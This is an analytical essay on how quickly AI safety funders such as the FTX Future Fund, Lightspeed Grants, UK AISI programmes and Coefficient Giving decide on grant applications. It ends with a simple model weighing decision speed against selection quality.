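The fund decided on a large majority of applications within about two weeks. About 12 per cent took longer. These were more complicated, arrived close to the deadline, came from unfamiliar fields or asked for larger sums. A month after the deadline about 30 were still open, and by 10 May about 99 per cent of applicants had an answer. Some people waited only because the fund's emails had bounced or landed in spam folders.

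Fast Grants kept to its promised time less well in April 2020. But the Future Fund's record mostly measures how quickly it rejected people, since most applications had little to do with its goals. About 200 of the 1,700 applications (12 per cent) waited longer, and all 69 winners could have been among them. The fund did approve some obvious cases very quickly.

One quick reading seems to have been enough to find most of the weak proposals. The first reviewer gave 340 applications, about a fifth of the total, at least 6 out of 10. The fund paid for 18 per cent of those, or about 61 of the 69 winners. Choosing among the 340 was much harder, and the team spent a lot of its time debating borderline cases. The first score may have influenced later reviewers, which would make it look more reliable than it was.

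The open call took the team about twice as long as it had hoped, and it decided not to run another for the time being. It had wanted to attract entrepreneurs from outside its usual circles, but most of the good applications came from people who already worked in its areas or belonged to the effective altruism movement. Many other applicants seemed to have adapted an existing project to fit one of the fund's themes, as Britain's medical funders had also found in 2020. One reader who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter heard about the fund only in mid-April, weeks after the call had closed. Another doubted that three weeks was long enough for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organisation. A short form helps people who already have a plan, which Fast Grants had required of its applicants in 2020.

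### A quick refusal in a small field

Beckstead (2022) wrote in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that two people read every application to the open call, and that two or more specialists usually read those that won funding. Staff also checked for legal problems and possible harm. The fund gave most rejected applicants no reasons. In the discussion that followed the post, Beckstead said that explaining more than 1,600 rejections would have taken too much time, and that a few badly worded explanations could lead to public disputes or threats of legal action.

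Ferenc Huszár, a reader who replied, found it hard to believe that a fund could judge thousands of proposals well in two weeks but couldn't tell people what it had concluded. Another reader, John Maxwell, had worked at a recruitment company that solved a similar problem by writing its advice in advance. Interviewers ticked boxes, and software put the matching paragraphs into an email. He estimated this took 30 seconds per candidate. At that rate, the Future Fund could have answered everyone it rejected in about 14 hours, plus the time to write the paragraphs. Robert Wiblin, who opposed detailed feedback, accepted that a simple list of reasons would probably be fine.

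Fast Grants doesn't seem to have explained its refusals either, but this mattered less. Ian David Moss pointed out in the same discussion that Fast Grants was tiny beside NIH, so it could take a looser approach. The Future Fund was on its way to becoming the largest funder in effective altruism. Another reader reported that some established organisations had received nothing, or much less than they asked for, and then had to explain to their own supporters what this meant about their work. An AI safety group turned down by one of its few possible funders would find it harder than a biologist turned down by Fast Grants to convince people that it had been unlucky in a crowded competition.

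### Regrantors

The Future Fund preferred its other experiment, which gave budgets to regrantors, people who award a funder's money on their own judgement. It began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by June 2022, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars (Future Fund, 2022). The regrantors recommended grants, and staff checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually approved the grants within 72 hours.

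By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. They had made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants. Those 60 were worth about $11 million, nearly half of which went to the organisation Ought for a research assistant built on a language model. About two thirds of all the regrants were under $50,000, and many of these paid for people to learn new skills or change careers.

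The best example of speed was a grant in biosecurity. A regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on the subject full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, which let him accept it before a law firm's offer expired. Early-career researchers in AI safety can face the same choice when a company or doctoral programme sets a deadline for accepting its offer.

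The fund estimated that regranting took its team less than half as much time per dollar as the open call. A reader asked whether this included the regrantors' own time. If it didn't, some of the work had only moved to them. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. The fund thought it would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants by value without giving the regrantor's opinion special weight. That is reassuring about waste, but the fund was judging its own programme after a few months.

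The 72 hours began when a regrantor sent in a recommendation, so a researcher who didn't know any regrantors couldn't start the process. The fund kept regrantors' names private. Its supporters argued, with good reason, that a public list would bring regrantors too many requests and too much flattery, and would help people with bad ideas find the most gullible regrantor. But once the open call had closed, a stranger to the field had no obvious way to apply.

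### The funder fails

On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's whole team resigned. In a letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a jury convicted him a year later.

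Some grantees never received the money they were promised. Others had received it and tried to pay it back before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Open Philanthropy's *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* let both groups apply for replacement funding, including people who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors and depositors.

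They had reason to worry, because American law lets the administrators of a bankrupt company try to recover gifts it made in the two years before it failed. Its creditors may have a better claim to the money than people who gave nothing in return. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within that period. FTX later sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and had received $2 million from the fund.

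Trust-based grantmaking usually means that the funder trusts the scientist, but at the Future Fund the grantees' trust in the funder turned out to matter more. Someone who left a job for a one-year grant was relying on a new foundation with one main donor, whose fortune depended on one company. She probably had less in savings than a university, and she may already have spent the grant when she learned she might have to return it.

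Few people seem to have thought about this beforehand. In May 2022 Peter Wildeford asked in a comment on Beckstead's post whether using FTX's name could damage effective altruism if the company had a scandal. Nobody from the fund answered, and his question was about reputation rather than whether grantees would be paid.

Administrators at the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked for proof that the foundation legally existed, and those at the Irvine campus couldn't confirm that it was a charity. In March Beckstead had told another applicant that the money might come from the foundation's non-profit company, a board member's charitable account, or somewhere else, depending on the case. Offices like these had slowed research in 2020, but their questions about the foundation were reasonable. Even satisfactory answers wouldn't have revealed that FTX was missing its customers' money.

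A fund can better protect its recipients if donors give the money to an independent charity before the fund promises any grants. Fast Grants, which ran through the Mercatus Center and stopped taking applications once it had committed its money, worked more like this. Paying each grant in full at the start also protects recipients from a broken promise, but not if the money was stolen.

### Waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund

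FTX's collapse left AI safety with less money and many people looking for a new funder. The Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious place to apply because it paid for small projects and for individuals who wanted to retrain. In 2023, unsure how much money it would have, the fund put on hold about the bottom 40 per cent of the grants it considered good enough to make. One person who had applied in late April replied that they had received neither a notice nor a rejection. Another person had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know about the hold, and suspected that it was why the applicant hadn't heard back.

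The founder of one small AI safety organisation later said that having to keep applying for grants was a main reason for closing it. The Long-Term Future Fund had given the organisation money before, but it ran out of money while waiting for another decision. The founder lost sleep and worried that another reminder would seem rude. By then the founder had in effect given up, so a grant would have come too late.

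This founder minded the uncertainty more than the length of the wait. Applicants can plan around a fund that promises an answer in 90 days and gives it in 85. A fund that promises 30 days and takes 35 is worse for them, even though the answer comes sooner. Publishing an average wait doesn't help much, since someone who has already waited longer than average still doesn't know whether the answer will come tomorrow or in two months.

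After the closure, other unhappy applicants got in touch. Some had won grants but found the experience bad enough that they never applied again, and a few left the field. Their accounts show a harm that the fund would find hard to see, because a decision not to reapply doesn't appear in its records. They don't establish how common the problem was, since people with good experiences had less reason to write.

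The founder wanted the fund to return to fixed rounds, with decision deadlines it could easily meet. One of the people who had run the fund disagreed, because some of its most valuable grants needed an answer very quickly while other proposals took a long time to judge. In a fixed round, people with simple requests would wait longer than necessary, and the fund might have to reject a promising but difficult proposal for lack of time. The founder replied that different funds should handle the urgent and the difficult cases, which seems right if donors will pay for more than one fund.

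The fund's problems continued. By August 2025, EA Funds, which runs it, had paused its grants for a time and was giving priority to registered charities. It asked everyone else, including individuals, to allow extra time.

### Lightspeed Grants

Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone Infrastructure, had spent more than five years choosing grants for the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he agreed with many of the applicants' complaints. When Lightcone launched Lightspeed Grants in June 2023, he wrote that existing funders could take months to reply, often without updates. He also blamed donors for waiting to see whether others would pay first.

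Lightspeed had $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn, and accepted requests for $5,000 to $5 million. The application form was meant to take one to two hours, and Lightcone held weekly video sessions where people who tended to put off applications could fill it in together. Individuals could apply without a charity's backing, because Lightspeed would find them a fiscal sponsor if they won a grant. Applicants would hear within 30 to 60 days, or within 14 if they explained why they needed a faster answer.

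About five evaluators judged the main round using the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses. Each evaluator estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each project. Software then calculates how that evaluator would spend their share of the budget if nobody else were giving. When several evaluators would fund the same thing, they split the cost. If four evaluators each give $1,000 to a project that needs only $1,000, each gets $750 back and spends it on their next choice. The software repeats this until there is almost nothing left to return. Lightcone described the assumptions behind the method as "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible".

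An evaluator can therefore fund a project that the other four consider worthless. This is close to the champion rule at Fast Grants, except that money spent on one favourite isn't available for the next.

Lightspeed's organisers said that everyone who asked for a fast answer got one within two weeks, and that the main decisions came on the promised date or perhaps a week or two later. They also mentioned a small problem, which they didn't describe, and said that they reversed some rejections when extra money arrived afterwards. One applicant remembered the decisions taking much longer than expected but still thought Lightspeed had handled the wait well, because it gave a clear date and kept people informed.

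| Fund | Promised time to decision | Achieved time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, April 2020 | 48 hours | over a week for many winners |
| Future Fund open call, 2022 | 14 days for most proposals | about two weeks for a large majority, longer for about 12% |
| Lightspeed urgent requests, 2023 | 14 days | within two weeks, as the organisers recalled |
| Lightspeed main round, 2023 | 30 to 60 days | on time or a week or two late, as the organisers recalled |

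Lightspeed gave away about $10 million, twice its original budget, but did not run a second round. The first had taken about eight months of staff time, much of it Habryka's, plus $20,000 for each of the five evaluators. Lightcone thought it would need around $500,000 a year to continue. That would be 5 per cent of $10 million, whereas running costs were under 3 per cent at Fast Grants, which got much of this work free.

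Donors were more willing to pay for grants than for the work of choosing them. According to Lightcone, Open Philanthropy was willing to support only Lightcone's work on LessWrong. FTX was also suing Lightcone for money, which made it awkward for Lightcone to hold millions of dollars meant for other people.

### Speculation grants

Lightspeed could answer urgent requests in two weeks because it borrowed people from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund has about 40 speculation grantors, who each have a budget and can make grants without waiting for the main round or persuading the others. Evaluators in the main round later review what each grantor funded. Lightspeed also reviewed its grantors' early grants, and raised or cut each grantor's budget according to how much good those grants seemed to have done.

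The arrangement gives grantors a reason to be careful without requiring anyone to check their decisions first. It works best if the evaluators can recognise a good grant a few months later, which is difficult for research that may take years. Grantors who want a larger budget may also favour projects that the evaluators will like, which could reduce the variety that comes from having 40 separate grantors.

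Speculation grants also became a way into the slower competition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form it has since replaced, required charities to win a speculation grant before they could enter a main round. Support from one of 40 grantmakers was enough for a project to be considered further. RADx Tech, NIH's programme for COVID-19 tests, had also used a quick review before a slower one.

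This route was harder for people working alone because, as of March 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund required individual researchers to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying. Finding a sponsor can take more time than a quick decision saves. Lightspeed had left sponsorship until after an applicant won a grant.

### Manifund's public regrantors

Manifund, which later handled the money for ACX Grants, revived regranting in 2023 but did it publicly. It published the names of its regrantors, and applicants could post a proposal on its website for any of them to consider. Anyone could read the proposal, see who had given money and why, and comment. Manifund checked that each grant was legal and unlikely to do harm, and otherwise left the choice to the regrantor.

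This solved one problem with the Future Fund's version, because a stranger could see whom to ask. It also exposed regrantors to the requests and flattery that the Future Fund's supporters had feared. A public page also helps when decisions are quick, because somebody who knows the field may point out that a regrantor has missed a serious flaw or is funding a friend. But some AI safety researchers need privacy. They may need to describe a weakness that others could exploit, or may not want an employer to know that they are looking for money to leave.

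### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023 OpenAI borrowed the Fast Grants name for *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It funded research on keeping AI systems safe when they become more capable than people. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half the money came from Schmidt's side. Leopold Aschenbrenner, previously one of the Future Fund's four team members, was among the OpenAI staff behind the programme.

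Laboratories, non-profit organisations and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in the field. OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the closing date, so early applicants could wait longer than four weeks. At the minimum grant size, $10 million would have paid for only 100 grants.

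OpenAI listed the problems it most wanted people to study. One was whether a strong AI system can learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor, as it would have to if people supervised a system cleverer than themselves. Others were how to understand what happens inside a model and how to use AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. Fast Grants had also fixed its subject in advance, which presumably made the applications easier to compare than those the Future Fund received. OpenAI employed specialists in these problems, whereas the founders of Fast Grants had to find specialists in their subject.

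But OpenAI had a stake in the findings, because it was developing the kind of system the research was meant to make safe. A laboratory hoping for a second grant might hesitate to publish results that embarrassed the company. Fast Grants' donors had no comparable stake in what scientists discovered about the coronavirus.

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. This failure was much milder than FTX's because OpenAI still had plenty of money. But a student whose one-year fellowship began that spring would have spent most of it without the team that designed the programme. If she had been paid, she could have continued her research, but she would have had to look elsewhere for advice and for someone who knew her work well enough to support the next stage.

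## 2024 to 2026: fast and slow funding as AI safety money grew

In May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the team behind its fast grants, the UK AI Safety Institute announced fast grants of its own. The British government had set up the institute the year before to test advanced AI systems. The institute planned about 20 small grants for research on "systemic" safety, meaning how hospitals, banks, power grids and other parts of society can withstand AI systems that fail or are misused. Its announcement, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), appeared on 22 May and gave no opening date for applications. Researchers could sign up for updates, and applications would follow "in due course".

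### Britain's systemic safety grants

Applications opened on 15 October, 146 days after the announcement. The general election probably explains some of the delay, since the prime minister called it that same day in May and a different party took office in July. By October the institute had dropped the word "fast" from the programme's name.

The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* described a first phase worth £4 million of the £8.5 million total, with grants of up to £200,000. Applicants had six weeks to apply, until 26 November. The government promised to confirm the winners at the end of January 2025 and make the awards in February.

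The UK AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), set out two stages of review. Outside reviewers would read every application and choose a shortlist by mid-December. Shortlisted applicants then had until 9 January to send a detailed budget, and a panel of experts would compare them. The first form needed only an approximate budget, which saved some work for applicants who weren't shortlisted. But project leaders had to work for an eligible organisation in Britain, so a researcher working alone could not apply, and the organisation had to finish its own checks before the deadline. Winners also had to attend regular meetings to present unfinished work, whereas Fast Grants had asked for a monthly email.

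The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced the 20 winners. It uses the name the institute took on 14 February 2025, according to its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, so the announcement came after that date, and it was public by 25 April. The winners were therefore announced between 80 and 150 days after the deadline, although they may have heard privately before then.

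The UK AI Security Institute reported that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82 before the panel met. That was about two applications per reviewer, compared with about 300 at Fast Grants. With so few to read, reviewers could assess them properly, and the subject called for many kinds of knowledge. The winning projects included studies of AI in judicial decisions, disinformation during security incidents, and software agents that operate a computer. Even so, 150 specialists is a large number for a programme awarding £4 million.

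The programme could fairly be called fast by the standards of British research councils, two of which ran the review. The planned wait from deadline to decision was about 66 days, compared with a median of 195 days for ordinary UKRI grants in 2025–26. But it was much slower than Fast Grants, which promised decisions in 48 hours, and UKRI's medical funders had needed only 20 to 34 days to rank their COVID-19 projects in early 2020. The awards came nine to eleven months after the programme was announced in May 2024. Roughly half of that time passed before applications opened, and faster review could not have shortened that part.

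The institute's next programme, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025 and also offered up to £200,000. It accepted applications at any time. By that June, the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* listed two to four weeks for a first answer, typically two weeks to write the full application with help from the institute's staff, and up to four weeks for a decision, or eight to ten weeks in all if the decision took the full four. Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the money, but any applicant has a reason to claim this.

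### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest programme, the Alignment Project, opened for applications on 30 July 2025, the day the UK government announced it. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities, and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Universities, start-ups, non-profit organisations and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply.

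Under the plan in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, applicants would send a short expression of interest by 10 September and hear back a week later. Each shortlisted team would then spend four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute, and a panel that did not include the sponsors would judge the final proposals. RADx Tech, the American programme for COVID-19 tests, had worked in much the same way. The institute also used a standard contract that winners could not negotiate, which removed one common source of delay.

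| | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 22 May 2024 | 30 July 2025 |
| Opened | 15 October 2024 | 30 July 2025 |
| Deadline | 26 November 2024 | 10 September 2025 |
| First answer due | mid-December 2024 | 17 September 2025 |
| Further details or full application due | 9 January 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| Decision due | end of January 2025 | 5 to 19 November 2025 |
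| Winners made public | between 14 February and 25 April 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Applications | over 300 | over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |

The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, as an international AI summit in India was ending. That was 163 days after the deadline and three months after the last date in the plan. Some winners may have heard earlier, since ministers often hold good news for a summit. But the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the grants as awarded that day.

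The coalition was also raising money in those months. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. If the coalition spent all of that on the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for about 33. The three-month wait looks much better if it nearly doubled the number of grants, though nobody has said that the coalition waited in order to raise more money.

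The short first form spared about 700 applicants the work of writing a full proposal. Of the applicants who did write one, six in ten won funding, compared with only a quarter of those shortlisted in the systemic safety programme.

The Alignment Project also attracted people the FTX Future Fund had wanted but mostly failed to reach. Applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and winners came from eight countries. The winners included the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and a Stanford team that wants to make the results of AI training easier to predict. The institute picked these examples to show its range, so they may not be typical. But a six-week, government-backed call with a well-known advisory board and grants of up to £1 million seems to have suited established professors better than a three-week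 call from a new foundation.

Winners also had to wait for their money after the decision. The institute pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can easily cover a researcher's salary for a month or two, but an independent team with no savings can't. For such a team, the payment rule may matter more than whether the decision took ten weeks or twenty.

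Ministers and the UK AI Security Institute both promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and called a similar programme that year "unlikely", although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Anyone who had an idea in February and planned to submit it in the summer lost six months. Impetus Grants had left applicants in the same position between rounds.

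### Money from the companies under study

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's contribution as $7.5 million and says the money is meant to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories.

This arrangement differed from OpenAI's 2023 fast grants, which its own staff designed. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quoted the company's assurance that its money would not influence how the institute chose projects and would only increase the number of vetted projects that received funding. But the institute had told applicants that each funder in the coalition could score proposals by its own criteria. The two statements can both be true, because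 OpenAI joined after the applications were in.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several charitable donors, started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million for independent research. Its first round of grants began in April 2024. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced its own closure in June 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the forum, which is the companies' industry body, has managed the money since then. It announced further grantees in December 2025 and is keeping the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. The fund's grants continued after its administrator failed, whereas FTX's did not survive FTX's collapse. But researchers who want this money to test the companies' models now have to apply to the companies' industry body.

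### A few hundred dollars in a few days

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made 77 rapid grants over a few months, totaling just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most covered computing costs for people testing AI models, training small ones or repeating published experiments. It has since raised the maximum grant to $10,000, widened the scope to include events and community building, and set a target of about five working days for a decision. Applicants for more than $5,000 may have to take a short call.

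The programme can move this quickly because it mostly funds people it has already taught. BlueDot looks for work in progress, one specific cost holding it up, and a reason to think the work matters. A course leader who has watched an applicant work for weeks already knows most of this. Fast Grants similarly relied on universities' vetting, but BlueDot's applicants need to have taken a course or joined the community around it.

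Careful review would make little sense for grants this small. An hour or two of a specialist's time could cost as much as a typical BlueDot grant, and if a project fails, the fund loses only a few hundred dollars. The danger is that many of these grants go to work that leads nowhere and nobody checks. BlueDot considers some of its less conventional grants its most valuable, but it made that judgement itself, soon after awarding them.

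Manifund, the charitable platform with public regrantors, described several other quick offers in mid-2026. Leo Gao, a donor, asked Manifund for help with small grants and opened his programme the same day. He had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety, and was still looking for projects. He wanted unusual and ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund, so he was applying the champion rule with a single reviewer. Another team was organising a $1 million round for existing and new Manifund proposals, with three of the platform's regrantors as its first reviewers.

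Manifund also recommended the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, run by Jueyan Zhang, for its speed. Manifund gave no figures, so the recommendation shows little beyond the fund's reputation among other grantmakers. The fund is also a partner in the Alignment Project, so one donor can use both fast and slow funding.

Companies can be generous with computing because it costs them less than it would cost researchers. On 24 August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the lab's service for giving AI models further training. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The lab, which had recently released two such models, suggested studying whether built-in safeguards can survive attempts to train them away, and why training a model on one narrow bad behavior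 sometimes makes it behave badly in general.

These credits would cover the same expense as most of BlueDot's grants, on a far larger scale. Researchers can spend them only on the donor's own service, so they don't cover living costs. They may be all that a graduate student with a stipend needs, but someone who has left a job to retrain needs a salary first.

### Two months, in stages

For mid-sized grants, private funders now mostly use the same design as the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's call for technical safety research started with a short form, so that only promising applicants had to write a full proposal.

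The Astralis Foundation used the same approach in autumn 2026 for a funding call on how "middle powers", such as Britain, Japan and Canada, can help make advanced AI safe. Together with Macroscopic Ventures, it expected to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. According to the foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the first form should take less than an hour for someone who already has a project in mind. Applicants can expect a first answer within four weeks and a final decision within eight, perhaps much sooner.

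The deadline was 23 October, but Astralis assessed applications as they arrived. An early applicant could have an answer before the call closed, while someone who applied on the last day might wait until 18 December. These response times are targets, and several earlier funds have missed theirs.

Eight weeks is close to what the other staged programmes planned. The systemic safety grants allowed about nine weeks from the deadline, and the Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund allowed eight to ten. Lightspeed Grants had promised its main decisions in 30 to 60 days. Funders with different money, subjects and legal duties settled on roughly the same figure, probably because each wanted a first sift, time for applicants to write more, and one meeting of busy people. A much quicker fund would have to give up one of these, as BlueDot has.

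### $160 million in six weeks

Coefficient Giving took less time to make its biggest technical AI safety grant than any of these programmes planned to take to decide on its own grants, except the tiny ones. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit research group founded the month before. Resolution reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

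Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up the mathematical theory of alignment, along with careful experiments. It argues that this work now happens at academic speed or in small non-profits, while the companies building advanced AI move much faster. Of the total, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Coefficient Giving also provides most of Transformer's funding. The $160 million commitment to Resolution is about 13 times that 2024 estimate, though it may cover several years of work. It is also more than three times the total Fast Grants gave away. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) put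 it at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it was a new non-profit.

Deciding on one large grant in six weeks is less difficult than it sounds, because Coefficient Giving had only one team to assess, could speak to it directly, and didn't have to treat 800 other applicants fairly. The six weeks also began with a conversation, which may be hard to get for a researcher whom nobody at the foundation knows. The condition on the last $52 million probably helped too. The foundation could approve the grant before it knew whether Resolution would find enough good people, because it could withhold that third of the money if Resolution didn't.

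A grant like this leaves Resolution to choose almost all of its projects itself, as the Arc Institute's scientists do, so a great deal now depends on one group's judgement. If Resolution's approach turns out to be mistaken, most of its $160 million may be wasted. The Alignment Project spread less than a quarter as much money over 60 teams with different ideas, so the failure of any one of its grants would hardly matter.

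Resolution also depends on one funder for now, as the Future Fund's grantees did, but hopes to raise money from others once it has results. Its committed funding includes a small budget for regranting to good alignment research elsewhere and to services the field shares. Some people whom Coefficient Giving has no time to assess may therefore be able to ask Resolution for money instead.

### The OpenAI Foundation

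The largest new sources of money are the fortunes that AI companies have created. OpenAI's non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake when the company restructured in 2025. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the stake at around $130 billion in March 2026 and reported that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion that year. In 2024 the foundation paid out about $7.6 million. Just under $2 million of that went to AI safety: $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for a superalignment grant.

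The $1 billion covers much more than safety research, including medicine, jobs and community programmes. The relevant part is AI Resilience, a programme led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Some months into the work, he wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under it. His essay *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effect of AI on young people. He added that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that the foundation now sees this as only one part.

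Zaremba did not say how much each area would receive. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, nearly as much as the whole Alignment Project. The OpenAI Foundation has said it wants to use model safety funding for independent testing of models, stronger industry standards, and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems.

Zaremba promised to publish the grants soon, but on 1 October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still presented his essay as the programme's latest news. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board in September, so at least one director can judge the technical work. Outsiders still can't tell how the foundation selects projects or how long applicants should expect to wait.

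### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's shares began trading in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Many employees became rich on paper the day trading began.

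Little of this money has to go to AI safety. The charities hoping for a share work on causes from global health to animal welfare, and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influenced many technology donors, called it a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. But even a small fraction would be very large by this field's standards. One per cent of the founders' pledge is $1.1 billion, about seven times the grant to Resolution.

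The timing is uncertain too. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the price could fall before then. In mid-2026, Manifund wrote of "vast torrents" of money from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation, but much of it was still a forecast. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which administers OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, although he thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier ones.

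FTX's grantees have reason to be careful with forecasts like these. Anthropic is a public company with audited accounts, which makes fraud on FTX's scale much less likely, but the value of pledged shares still depends on their price when the donor sells them.

### Who will read the applications

FAR.AI, a non-profit that carries out and funds AI safety research, is the clearest example of a funder with more money than time to evaluate applicants. Open Philanthropy gave it $12 million to distribute. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* explained that "due to limited evaluation capacity" the organisation could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, but that it hoped to open public calls soon.

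Nomination is a cheap way to screen candidates at first, because the experts do it unpaid and mostly from memory. It also excludes anyone the experts haven't met, just as the Future Fund's private regrantors excluded people they didn't know. FAR.AI's listed grants went to researchers at established universities, including Berkeley and ETH Zurich, who would probably have done well in an open call. Nomination most disadvantages people with no adviser or employer to put their names forward.

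New funders need staff to give their money away, and they hire some of them from existing funders. The OpenAI Foundation hired its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, from Coefficient Giving, and in March it was still looking for an executive director. Trefethen works on health, so his move didn't directly take anyone away from AI safety, but a foundation that wanted alignment specialists would have to recruit from a much smaller group. To give away $33 million in grants of the Alignment Project's average size, it would need to make about 55 grants, which would be nearly as much work as that entire programme.

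Other evidence suggests the opposite. The British research councils found more than 150 reviewers for the systemic safety grants, whose subjects were broad enough that specialists in law, medicine or engineering could help. In February 2026, OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project went to projects that had already passed review. By then the institute had enough people to identify good proposals but had been short of money to fund them.

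Researchers may be scarcer than either. Coefficient Giving made part of Resolution's grant depend on hiring, which suggests it was unsure whether Resolution could hire enough good people with $160 million. BlueDot has approached people and suggested they apply for funding for work they were already doing. Gao was still looking for projects after making ten grants. By their own accounts, none of these funders was turning away many excellent applicants because it lacked people to review applications.

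The shortages of reviewers and researchers are hard to separate, because the people best able to judge a proposal in alignment theory are mostly people who could do the research themselves. Resolution pays well above the usual rates at universities and non-profits. Each large grant that lets a research group hire at those salaries probably makes it a little harder for the next fund to find reviewers.

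## How much accuracy a faster decision is worth

Most funders of mid-sized AI safety grants now plan to decide in about eight weeks. Fast Grants promised decisions in two days, and NIH typically takes at least 200. A slow funder delays every project it supports, but it may also choose better projects. A simple model shows how much better those projects must be to make up for the delay. The model is only an illustration, and no funder or study discussed here uses it.

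Suppose a project's value halves every H months that it waits to start, and a fast funder decides D months sooner than a slow one. If both funders' projects could start on the same day, the fast funder's would be worth q times as much on average as the slow funder's, where q is probably less than 1. But the slow funder's projects start D months later, which reduces their value to 2^(−D/H) of what it would have been. If both funders make the same number of equally expensive grants, the fast funder does more good when q is greater than 2^(−D/H).

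Deciding in two days instead of 200 saves about 6.5 months. If H is 6, the slow funder's projects lose slightly more than half their value in that time, so the fast funder breaks even if its choices are 47 per cent as good. The table gives this break-even value of q for other cases.

| Months for a project's value to halve (H) | Two days against 200 days | Two days against eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
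| 6 | 47% | 81% |
| 12 | 69% | 90% |
| 24 | 83% | 95% |
| 60 | 93% | 98% |

A funder that cuts its decision time from 200 days to eight weeks saves 4.7 months. Going from eight weeks to two days saves only another 1.8 months, so the case for the second cut is much weaker unless projects lose value very quickly.

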